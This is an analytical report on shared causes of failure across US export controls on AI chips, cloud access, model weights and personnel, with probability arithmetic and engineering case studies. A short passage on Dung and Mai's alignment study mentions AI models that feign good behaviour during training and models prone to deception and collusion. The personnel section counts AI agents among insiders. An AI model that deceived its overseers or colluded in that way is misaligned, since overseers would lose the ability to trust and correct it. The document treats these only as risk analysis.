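# Shared causes of failure across chip, cloud, model-weight and personnel controls on AI

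## The four kinds of control and what it means for one to fail

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep companies in China from getting the computing power used for the most advanced AI models. American AI companies also guard their models and check the people who work on them. These measures fall into four kinds of control, or layers. The chip layer restricts the sale of the processors that train and run AI models. The cloud layer restricts remote use of such chips in data centres, usually by customers who rent them from a cloud company. The weight layer guards model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The personnel layer covers people who know how to build chips and models,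 or who can log in to the systems that hold them.

Four layers of control protect less than four separate obstacles would if a single event can disable several of them. The layers share much of their machinery, beginning with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS writes and enforces most export controls on AI technology and issues licences under them. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations. The departments of Defense, Energy and State also review licence applications, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

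BIS also keeps the Entity List of named foreign organisations, to which nobody may send controlled US goods without a licence. In 2025 BIS extended the restriction to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended the extension for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless renewed. During such a suspension, an unlisted subsidiary can buy goods without the licence its listed parent would need, unless another rule prevents it.

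### Chips

An exporter needs a BIS licence to send an advanced AI chip to China, to any other country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), or to Macau. China matters most here. The location of the buyer's headquarters matters as well as the delivery address. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, describe guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that the rule covers a buyer in Singapore, for example, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China.

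Chips that require an export licence can still be exported if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves the application. In January 2026, BIS began to review applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming refusal (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One condition in the Federal Register text is that the final recipient must screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. Control of cloud access therefore depends partly on a promise attached to a chip licence.

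BIS officers see licence applications but not most sales. Chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors do the everyday checking. They have to find out who is buying, who owns the buyer and where the machines will run, largely from documents the buyer supplies. The usual weak point is diversion, which means moving lawfully sold goods to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. For example, the chip layer has failed if a reseller in Malaysia orders thousands of chips for a local data centre and ships them on to Shenzhen.

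### Rented computing power

For years, a company that could not buy the chips could rent them. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network did not fall under its regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export law applies to transfers of goods and information, and a customer who sends in data and gets results back receives neither the chip nor the code that runs on it.

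That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It requires exporters to obtain a licence for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to China-headquartered companies. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

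The duty applies to the hardware, not the rental contract. A data centre that later takes on such customers, using chips it already owns, needs a licence for the change of use. In practice, data centre operators now have to check who owns each large customer, as chip sellers do. The cloud layer would fail, for example, if a cloud company rented several thousand chips to a start-up in Singapore for half a year without learning that a Chinese laboratory owned the start-up through two holding companies.

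Many developers run a finished model on their own servers and let customers send it questions. The rule largely does not cover this use. BIS has historically held that using hosted software is not an export as long as the customer cannot download it. Who can be a customer then depends mostly on the developer's terms of service.

### Model weights

Model weights are files, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and the owner may never notice the theft. Laboratories protect them with ordinary computer security measures: they encrypt the files, let only a few staff read them, limit how much data can leave the network, and monitor everyone who accesses them. Model-weight controls have failed if hackers working for a foreign state copy an unreleased model out of a laboratory's network.

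For a time the United States also had a legal control on weights, at least on paper. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a new controlled technology category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computing operations. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a company would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. The rule made an exception for trusted recipients in the United States and close partners such as Japan and the United Kingdom, provided they stored the weights in facilities that met a security baseline. BIS would have applied a presumption of refusal to recipients with headquarters elsewhere. The control excluded openly published models and closed models weaker than the best open one. It reached abroad through the chip rules, covering weights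 produced in another country if the developer had used chips that BIS controls.

Nobody ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for model weights (category 4E091). The compliance date was 15 May 2025, but Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* records that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials that month not to enforce the rule. The requirement was still in the regulations in June 2026. BIS removed 4E091 in the November 2026 rule that also dealt with remote access, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

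As of December 2026, no US export rule requires a licence for model weights as such. General rules may still apply to a company that knowingly sends unpublished weights to an organisation on the Entity List, but they restrict transfers and do not require anyone to secure the weights against theft. Outside export law, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights, and the European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Neither law sets a specific level of protection, so the security of the weights depends mostly on what each company has decided to build.

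### People

Knowledge can reach a barred company without anyone shipping goods or sending files across a border. US law partly addresses this through the deemed export rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?*, an employer who releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country, and needs a licence if a shipment there would need one. "Technology" here means information for developing, producing or using a controlled item. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents, people with protected status such as refugees, or research that scientists ordinarily publish.

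The deemed-export rule looks like the main part of the personnel layer, but it covers surprisingly little of AI. The licence requirements for advanced AI chips extend to the software and technology behind them, but as of June 2026, *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online copy of the regulations, exempts deemed exports from those requirements. Under these provisions, a company that needs a licence to send chip designs to Beijing can show them to a Chinese engineer in California without one. Technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest generation of chips, comes under a separate paragraph, which does apply the deemed-export rules to people whose most recent citizenship is Chinese.

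Employer vetting and trade-secret law fill some of the gap. Companies check backgrounds, restrict access by role and watch for unusual copying. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing a trade secret a federal crime, with heavier penalties if the thief means to benefit a foreign government, and the owner can also sue. A secret qualifies only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it, which gives companies a reason to guard their knowledge but does not require them to. The personnel layer has failed if an engineer with authorised access copies a laboratory's training methods to a private account and takes them to a barred competitor. Such an engineer is an insider, a term that also covers AI agents with authorised access to a protected system.

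### Who does what, and under what obligation

| | Chip layer | Cloud layer | Weight layer | Personnel layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | AI chips and the servers that contain them | The computing power of those chips | Trained models | Know-how and access to systems |
| Who writes the rule | BIS | BIS, with a text from the Treasury and the National Security Council | Mainly the AI companies | BIS for deemed exports, Congress for theft, employers for vetting |
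| Who applies it daily | Chip makers, server makers, distributors, BIS licensing staff | Data-centre and cloud companies, chip sellers | Security teams at AI companies and their cloud hosts | Employers |
| Who detects a breach | Sellers, BIS agents, customs officers | Data-centre and cloud companies, BIS agents | The same security teams, sometimes intelligence agencies | Employers, the FBI |
| Who punishes it | BIS with fines and export bans, the Justice Department with prosecutions | BIS and the Justice Department | The Justice Department, and companies through lawsuits | BIS, the Justice Department, employers |
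| Legal duty today? | Yes | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | No export licence for weights as such; the level of security is company practice | Licences for some technology; vetting is mostly company practice |

Under the cloud rule, data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to China-headquartered companies have a 90-day period, ending 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Until then, some of the access the rule is meant to stop can lawfully continue.

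Under all four kinds of control, the companies that apply the rule are also among the first who could notice a breach. A distributor that reports a suspicious customer loses a sale, and a laboratory that reports a theft admits that its security failed. Legal duties at least penalise silence, but the government can withdraw them by publishing a notice, as it did with the model-weight licence. A company can relax its vetting or network security without any notice, and outsiders may learn of it only after something has gone wrong.

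### What counts as a failure

The controls exist to stop barred actors from using frontier AI on a scale that matters. Frontier AI means models at or near the best that exist. A barred actor is anyone the controls are meant to exclude, in most cases a company headquartered in China. A control fails when a barred actor gets past it on that scale, whether or not anyone notices.

The regulations offer two very different thresholds for "a scale that matters". According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The old weight control began at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, which 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic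 would take roughly ten years to perform. A barred company just over the rental threshold could therefore run a strong model for a great many users but could not train one at the frontier in any useful time. Neither threshold is a natural boundary. It is clear that a single smuggled server is not a layer failure and that tens of thousands of chips are, but between the two the answer depends on whether the worry is training models or running them.

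The definition depends on use, so a layer can fail even when nobody breaks the law. A Chinese company that rented a large cluster in Malaysia in 2025 may have broken no US export rule, but the cloud layer still failed, because the chip rule already barred that company from owning the same hardware. Detected cases don't measure how often a layer fails, because seizures and prosecutions include only the attempts that somebody noticed.

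Some layers also block alternative routes to the same thing, so one cannot make up for the other's failure. A barred company needs computing power and a model. It can get computing power by smuggling chips or by renting them, so a failure of either the chip layer or the cloud layer is enough. It can get a model by stealing weights, training its own with knowledge that somebody has carried out of a laboratory, or downloading an openly published one, which no layer protects. Strengthening the layer on one route does little good while the layer on the other stays weak, even if their failures have nothing to do with each other.

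### Failing together and failing in turn

Suppose a shop has two burglar alarms, alarm A on the door and alarm B, which senses movement inside. Their failures are independent if learning that one has failed does not change the probability that the other has failed. In symbols, P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails), where the bar means "given that". If each alarm fails one night in a hundred and the failures are independent, both fail on the same night only one night in ten thousand.

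Now suppose both alarms share a power supply. If it cuts out, both stop working. This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more layers fail because of the same event or condition. An owner who finds the door alarm dead now has good reason to suspect the movement sensor too, and the figure of one night in ten thousand is far too optimistic. In a cascading failure, the failure of one layer causes another to fail, as when a burglar gets past the door alarm, reaches the cupboard behind the counter and unplugs the movement sensor.

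People often confuse both patterns with similarity. The chip and cloud rules come from the same regulations and apply the same headquarters test to the same group of countries. That similarity is a reason to look for a shared cause, but it does not prove that the two fail together. A smuggler who relabels crates may fool a customs officer but gain nothing against a cloud company that investigates who owns its customers. Dissimilar layers can also have the same weakness. If a laboratory's protection of its weights and a data centre's customer checks both rely on one company's software to confirm who is logging in, a flaw in that software weakens both.

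In a mild real case of a common cause, one order from the head of BIS in May 2025 weakened both chip and model-weight controls. It stopped enforcement of two licence requirements created by the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide one for advanced chips and one for model weights. The chip layer did not fail, because the older chip controls on China stayed in force.

A cascade could start with a Chinese company that secretly owns a data-centre business in Malaysia and uses false papers to obtain chips for it. The chip layer has then failed, and the cloud layer fails too, because the company owns the business that should refuse it as a customer. Similarly, when an engineer sells a password to a foreign intelligence service, a failure in the personnel layer leads to one in the weight layer.

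Common causes and cascades need different remedies. The shop owner needs a second power supply to guard against a common cause, and improving either alarm wastes money as long as both run on the same supply. The owner needs a lock on the cupboard to guard against a cascade. Cascades also take time, sometimes months, so somebody who discovers the first failure may be able to prevent the next, while a common cause may leave no time to act.

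### A blank dependency map

A dependency map is a table showing how strongly each layer depends on each possible shared cause of failure. The map below lists six possible causes. Taiwan is included because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a blockade or war there would change both the supply of chips and the priorities of the governments and companies that control them. Each empty cell can be filled in with "none", "weak" or "strong" for now, based on how much more likely the layer would be to fail if the cause on the left occurred. A row with two or more strong entries marks a possible common-cause failure.

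| Candidate cause | Chip layer | Cloud layer | Weight layer | Personnel layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One enforcement agency | | | | |
| One government's decisions | | | | |
| The same companies | | | | |
| The same security technology | | | | |
| Insiders, human or AI | | | | |
| A Taiwan crisis | | | | |

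## How to trace shared causes and calculate their effect

The blank dependency map lists six possible causes that someone had already thought of. An analyst is more likely to find others by starting from the layers. The four layers form six pairs, and for each pair the analyst asks who decides, who pays, who would notice a breach, who holds the keys, and which outside event would hit both. If both layers have the same answer to a question, that answer is a candidate for a common cause, a single event or condition that makes both fail.

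### Five questions for each pair of layers

| Question | What two layers might share | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An official who can suspend or waive both controls | Rule texts, past suspensions, licence conditions |
| Who pays? | One agency budget, or one company that loses sales by enforcing either control | Appropriations, company accounts |
| Who would notice? | One team of investigators, or one set of records | Case files, audits, staffing figures |
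| Who holds the keys? | An administrator, supplier or program with access to both | Access lists, contracts, past intrusions |
| Which outside event hits both? | A war, a power cut, a change of government | Earlier events, contingency plans |

The analyst has to trace what each control depends on until they reach something that could fail on a particular day, such as a login service, a budget line or an official with the authority to sign a suspension. "The government" or "the cloud company" is too broad to be useful. At this level of detail, the analyst may find that two controls that look separate on an organisation chart share a dependency, or that two under the same agency depend on different staff.

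Each layer then gets a mark for each cause. "None" means the layer is no more likely to fail if the cause occurs, "partial" means it is more likely to fail but may hold, and "full" means it fails whenever the cause occurs. These marks replace the rough "none", "weak" and "strong" of the blank map. Every mark needs a date, a piece of evidence and a note on whether that evidence is a document, an allegation or only an inference. This applies equally to "none", so a cell should stay empty if nobody has looked for evidence.

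The May 2025 order that stopped enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule can serve as a practice case. Its effect on the legal control on weights is marked "full", but companies kept their own security in place, so the effect on the weight layer as a whole is marked "partial". The chip layer is also marked "partial" because its older controls on China remained. The same order today would be marked "none" for weights, because there is no licence requirement left to suspend. Published documents support all of these marks, but one of them went out of date within eighteen months.

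Examining pairs of layers is only a first step. When the same official or supplier turns up in several pairs, the analyst should combine the answers into one row of the map, because a cause that reaches four layers can do far more damage than one that reaches two.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows what a map can miss. The plant had two divisions of safety equipment, so that one could protect the reactor if the other failed. On 22 March 1975 workers had run extra cables through a wall and were resealing the hole. They held a candle to the temporary seal to check for draughts, and the seal caught fire. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the accident to other operators twelve days later in *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975). According to the bulletin, the workers tried to put out the flames on their side of the wall and apparently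 did not realise that the draught was spreading the fire on the other side.

The cables burned for about seven and a half hours. According to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), the fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and many of those of a second. Circuits in both safety divisions failed, which nobody had expected, and the control panel lights gave false readings, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. This made it harder for the operators to see what had failed. They kept the core cool by lowering the pressure in the reactor and pumping in water with a makeshift arrangement.

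A diagram of the safety systems at Browns Ferry would have shown two divisions, but their cables ran close enough together for one fire to reach both. The plant received its construction permit in 1966, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers did not issue a standard for keeping such circuits independent until 1974, according to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*. Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) cautioned in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, the NRC review group's report, that much of what seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before.

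Regulators had feared that water would short-circuit the electrical equipment and disable the backup systems, so they encouraged plants to install carbon dioxide extinguishers in rooms full of cables. The gas did not put out the Browns Ferry fire, but water eventually did. According to the NRC's account, using water early would have significantly reduced the length of the fire and the damage, so the precaution against one shared cause of failure (water) made another (fire) worse.

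The accident began during a modification, and export controls change far more often than reactors do. Each change can create a link that earlier maps don't show. BIS created one in January 2026 when it attached a customer-screening condition to some chip licences. The questions therefore need to be asked again after every new rule.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose each of the four layers fails with probability 0.1 in a given year. This figure and the others in the calculation are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the failures are independent, the probability that all four layers fail in the same year is

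0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one year in ten thousand.

Now suppose that a shock which disables all four layers at once occurs with probability 0.02 a year. Each layer still fails with a total probability of 0.1, but 0.02 of that now comes from the shock. The beta factor is the share of a layer's failure probability that comes from causes which disable the other layers too, so here it is 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2. In a year without the shock, each layer fails for its own reasons with probability *q*, where

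0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.1, which gives *q* ≈ 0.0816.

All four layers fail if the shock occurs, or if it does not occur and they all happen to fail separately:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.020.

The result is 200 times higher than if the layers failed independently, although no single layer has become less reliable. Separate failures that happen to coincide add only about 0.00004 to the total. Making one layer more reliable in ordinary years would hardly change the total, because the shock would still disable that layer along with the rest.

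Even a rare shock has a large effect. If its probability is 0.001, the beta factor falls to 0.01, but the probability that all four layers fail is still 0.0011, about 11 times what it would be if they failed independently. Improving the layers in other respects cannot bring the joint probability below the probability of the shock.

Many shared causes only weaken the layers. Suppose that in eight years out of nine each layer fails with probability 0.05, and in the ninth, when the enforcement agency has lost half its staff, with probability 0.5. The average over nine years is still 0.1. Within any one year the failures are independent, so all four layers fail with probability 0.05<sup>4</sup> = 0.00000625 in an ordinary year and 0.5<sup>4</sup> = 0.0625 in the bad one. On average that makes

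(8 × 0.00000625 + 0.0625) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.007,

which is about 70 times the figure for independent layers. Someone who studied only the long-run averages would see four layers that each fail one year in ten and would have no reason to suspect a link.

With the same numbers, if the layers are independent, learning that the chip layer has failed leaves the probability that the cloud layer fails in the same year at 10 per cent. With the 0.02 shock, that probability rises to 27 per cent. With the bad year it rises to 30 per cent, because the chip failure is evidence that this is the bad year. The bad year therefore links any two layers slightly more closely than the shock does, but the shock makes all four fail together nearly three times as often. An analyst who compares only pairs of layers can detect a shared cause but cannot tell how many layers it will take down.

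The number of layers that a shared cause reaches greatly affects the probability that all four fail. If the 0.02 shock disables only the chip and cloud layers, and the other two fail independently, that probability is 0.00027. This is less than three times what it would be if all four layers failed independently, whereas a shock that disables all four makes it 200 times as high.

### Whether the attacker must pass every layer or only one

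These results assume that an attacker has to get past all four layers. If any single failure is enough, the shock lowers the risk. The probability of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 34.4 per cent with independent layers and 30.3 per cent with the 0.02 shock. The average number of layer failures is the same in both cases, but the shock causes more of them to fall in the same year, which leaves more years with none. Before calculating anything, an analyst has to establish whether the attacker must get past every layer or only one.

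The fall from 34.4 to 30.3 per cent does not always mean less harm, because the years in which everything fails at once may do more harm than the scattered failures they replace. The calculation also assumes that the original estimate of 0.1 already included the shock. If an analyst discovers a shock that the estimate left out, it adds to the estimated risk, and the probability of at least one failure rises to 35.7 per cent.

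A barred company needs both computing power, which it can get if either the chip or the cloud control fails, and a model, which it can get if either the weight or the personnel control fails. The controls on AI therefore fit neither extreme. If each control fails independently with probability 0.1, the company gets computing power with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 0.19, a model with the same probability, and both with probability 0.19<sup>2</sup>, or 3.6 per cent. The last column of the table applies this rule.

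| Illustrative assumption | All four layers must fail | One failure is enough | Chip or cloud must fail, and so must weights or personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.01% | 34.4% | 3.6% |
| Shared shock, probability 0.001 | 0.11% | 34.2% | 3.6% |
| Shared shock, probability 0.02 | 2.0% | 30.3% | 4.4% |
| One bad year in nine | 0.7% | 26.9% | 7.1% |

Even with no shared cause, 3.6 per cent is 361 times the product of the four probabilities. Most of the apparent safety of four layers disappears once the attacker has a choice of routes. Shared causes still raise the risk in the last column, but no longer by a factor of hundreds. The bad year now raises it more than the shock does, because a company that needs only one failure on each side gains a lot when every layer is weak.

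The effect also depends on which layers share the cause. A 0.02 shock that disables only the chip and cloud layers lowers the last column to 3.3 per cent, because both layers control computing power and the company needs to get past only one of them. A shock that disables the cloud and weight layers raises it to 4.9 per cent, more than a shock to all four, because it gives the company computing power and a model together. The pairs to examine first are therefore the four that join a control on computing power to a control on models: chip and weights, chip and personnel, cloud and weights, and cloud and personnel. If an openly published model is good enough for the company's purposes, it needs only computing power. The risk is then 19 per cent if the chip and cloud layers are independent, and a shared cause lowers it slightly.

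### Separate work with the same mistakes

Layers that share no official, supplier or building can still fail together. Software engineers found this out when they tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method improves reliability most if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson directly tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

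Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar signals and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

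Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right results in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, and in two cases eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together about 126 times. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance.

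About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but the two can give different results on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so studying at the same university does not explain them. The most experienced programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

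Knight and Leveson offered two main explanations, and both apply to export controls. The first is that some parts of a problem may be harder than the rest for everybody. A chip distributor in Taipei and a cloud company in Virginia that have never been in contact may both be fooled by a shell company with three tiers of nominee owners, because such companies are hard to see through. The five questions would not reveal this weakness, so an analyst needs to add a sixth about which cases are hard for both layers. The second explanation is that ordinary testing catches the faults peculiar to one program but misses the shared ones. Routine audits could likewise make each layer more reliable while raising the proportion of its remaining failures that it shares with other layers.

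Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment covered only one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They also cautioned that the result does not mean separate versions are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Interest in the method has since revived because language models have made extra versions cheap, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Using a single model to write all the versions adds another possible source of common mistakes.

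AI safety research has a closer parallel to the dependency map. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) checked seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one had nearly the same weaknesses, and developers can add all three cheaply to current models. All three could fail if AI abilities advance very far or very suddenly, if a model learns early to feign good behaviour, if narrow training on something harmful spoils its wider conduct, if checking an answer is no easier than producing it, or if lessons from training carry over badly to new situations. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses cost the most to adopt.

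These findings are judgements that aren't based on failure rates, and such judgements can be inconsistent even within one paper. According to the text, AIs trained by iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AIs to solve, may be prone to deception and collusion, but according to the table, the technique has neither problem. Inconsistencies like this are a good reason to write the evidence next to each mark on a dependency map.

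Dung and Mai also argue that a technique can deserve priority even if it fails more often than the rest, provided it fails in different circumstances. Suppose a government has one layer that fails with probability 0.1 and wants to add a second, and an attacker must pass both. If the second layer also fails with probability 0.1 but shares the 0.02 shock, both fail with probability 0.027. If it instead fails with probability 0.2 but independently of the first, the probability that both fail drops to 0.020.

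### When the attacker is looking for joint failures

Unlike fires and programming errors, smugglers and intelligence services act deliberately. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, an essay on stacking several layers of protection, OscarD (2025) argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and target its weakest point. A strong enough attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so one very secure layer may be worth more. When the online magazine Foom covered Dung and Mai's study, a reader similarly objected that it hardly matters whether failures are normally correlated, because the adversary can make them coincide. The article's author accepted the criticism.

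The objection is right that past failures are a poor guide to a determined attacker. Suppose that eight attackers out of nine are small resellers who get past any given layer with probability 0.05, and that the ninth works for a state and succeeds half the time. These are the numbers from the bad-year example, with attackers in place of years, so the average probability of getting past all four layers is again 0.007. The state-backed attacker's probability is 0.0625, about nine times the average. A record made up mostly of resellers' attempts would provide very little evidence about that attacker. Each class of attacker therefore needs a separate estimate, just as good and bad years do.

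Attackers can also choose their moment and try again. A company that waits for the year when enforcement is weakest faces the bad-year odds, whatever the long-run average may be. And it does not have to beat every layer on the same day. A smuggled chip still works two years later, while somebody else is copying the model. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts on each layer, with a 10 per cent chance of success each time, and keeps whatever it gains, it eventually passes all four with probability

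(1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.18.

If each attempt had to beat all four layers at once, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds would be 0.001. Defenders learn from failed attempts and stolen models go out of date, so 0.18 is too high for most cases. But the calculation shows that layers should count as "failing together" if they all fail while the first gain is still useful.

The objection goes too far when it assumes that coordinating attacks on several layers takes no extra effort. Smuggling servers through Malaysia takes freight agents and false invoices, while copying model weights takes skilled hackers or a bribed employee. An attacker who can do one cannot necessarily do the other, and each attempt is another chance to be caught. OscarD grants that even a layer that fails may delay an attacker, raise the alarm and use up the attacker's resources. But if one stolen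 administrator account opens both a cloud company's customer records and a laboratory's weight store, the attacker gets past two layers with a single theft, so an intelligent adversary will look for shared causes first.

An adversary is therefore a reason to draw the map, but changes how the analyst uses it. Instead of multiplying probabilities, the analyst can count how many different things an attacker must defeat. Reliability engineers call a set of failures that is just enough to bring a system down a minimal cut set. A barred company that needs false export papers for the chips and a bribed engineer for the model faces a set with two members, which call for different skills. If the stolen account gives it both the computing power and the model, the set has one member, and high average reliability across the four layers provides little protection.

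OscarD prefers a single strong layer. Against the state-backed attacker, one layer that holds 95 per cent of the time has a failure probability of 0.05, slightly lower than the 0.0625 for four layers that each hold half the time. The difference is small, and the calculation leaves out causes that no attacker controls. For example, a government can quickly suspend its one strong control for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

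### What a beta factor can mean with almost no data

Nuclear safety analysts estimate a beta factor from counted failures. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures at US nuclear plants for the NRC, but even there recent data are becoming scarce. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 164 such events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, of which only two were complete failures. With fewer events to estimate from, the researchers say they may need a new method.

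Nobody has a comparable count for export controls. The cloud rule is only a few weeks old, and detected cases are an unknown share of all chip smuggling. An estimate requires the total number of layer failures and the number with a shared cause, and neither figure exists.

Engineering figures for shared-cause failures can't be applied to controls as different as a customs check and a password system. Ma and colleagues found that the figures vary widely even among pumps and valves. For one class of failure in motor-driven pumps, they put the share of events in which exactly two pumps failed at 1.1 per cent overall, but at 3.5 per cent when the cause was environmental, a category that includes fire, heat and vibration. They also report concern about applying figures from inside one reactor unit to equipment in neighbouring units, where the links are probably weaker.

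More data would help less than one might expect. Suppose investigators had a representative sample of 20 layer failures and found no shared cause behind any of them. At 95 per cent confidence, the beta factor could still be as high as 0.14. In the example with four layers, a beta factor of just 0.001 is enough to double the probability that all four fail. To show with the same confidence that the beta factor is below 0.001, investigators would need about 3,000 failures, none with a shared cause. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software. They argued that at very high levels of reliability, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and that the informal case for this assumption is too weak to make it an axiom.

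For AI controls, then, a beta factor can only express an assumption, but it can still show which conclusions hold when that assumption changes. Beta factors of 0.01 and 0.2 give joint failure probabilities of 0.0011 and 0.020, which differ by a factor of 18, so nobody should quote either as the risk. Both are more than ten times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the four layers' failure probabilities, so that product is far too low at either value. If a decision would change between a low and a plausible high beta factor, the analyst should report that and leave the decision open.

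A single beta factor also treats every shared cause as disabling all the layers completely, so it cannot represent a staff shortage that weakens two of them. Ma and colleagues recommend modeling known dependencies directly for digital control systems, whose failure can affect several pieces of equipment at once. The same approach suits export controls. If one official can suspend two rules, the calculation should include that suspension as a separate event, with a range of probabilities and a list of the layers it affects. The beta factor can then represent the shared causes that nobody has found yet.

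## Dependence on one enforcement agency

To fill in the first row of the dependency map, an analyst must estimate how much more likely each layer is to fail if BIS cannot do its work. The estimates differ by layer because BIS runs the rules on computing power, while companies and federal investigators do most of the work of protecting models.

| Layer | Tasks that fall to BIS | Tasks that others carry out |
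|---|---|---|
| Chip | Licences, the Entity List, checks on buyers abroad, civil fines | Sellers check customers, US and allied customs stop shipments, the Justice Department prosecutes |
| Cloud | Licences for chips in data centres that supply China-headquartered companies | Data-centre and cloud companies check customers |
| Weight | Almost none since BIS removed the licence requirement in November 2026 | AI companies secure their networks, the FBI investigates theft |
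| Personnel | Licences for deemed exports | The State Department issues visas, employers vet staff, the FBI and Justice Department pursue trade-secret cases |

Chip sellers use the Entity List to decide who may buy, and cloud companies that screen customers by name can use the same list, so a company that BIS fails to add may get past both checks.

BIS also does a lot of work unrelated to AI. It investigates whether imports threaten national security, which is the legal basis for tariffs on steel, cars and other goods under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law. It keeps Chinese and Russian software out of American cars and enforces the laws against joining foreign boycotts.

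### Posts, money and cases

According to GAO, BIS grew from 403 funded posts in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in fiscal year 2024, and its funding roughly doubled. About 60 per cent of the extra money came in 2022 and 2023. BIS used it mainly for controls on Russia and for a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, so these totals overstate the growth in staff available for AI chips. GAO also found that BIS had last planned its workforce as a whole in 2016, six years before the chip controls began. Since then it has estimated its staffing needs one budget at a time.

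Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) field agents carry an average of 23 cases each, while FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar export work typically carry 6 to 10, according to the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. The document's summary gives a different figure, 26 cases and another 19 leads per agent, with no explanation for the difference. BIS has a reason to count generously because it is asking for money, but even the lower figure is more than twice the top of the range for the other two agencies.

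For 2026 the administration asked for $303 million for BIS. The House Appropriations Committee backed that amount in its *FY26 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*, but Congress settled on $235 million, according to the committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*. For 2027 the administration has asked for $450 million. The White House's *Department of Commerce* (2026), a chapter of the president's budget, allots $301 million of this to enforcement, up from $122 million. The unit that handles both licences and tariff investigations would get $118 million, up from $82 million. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

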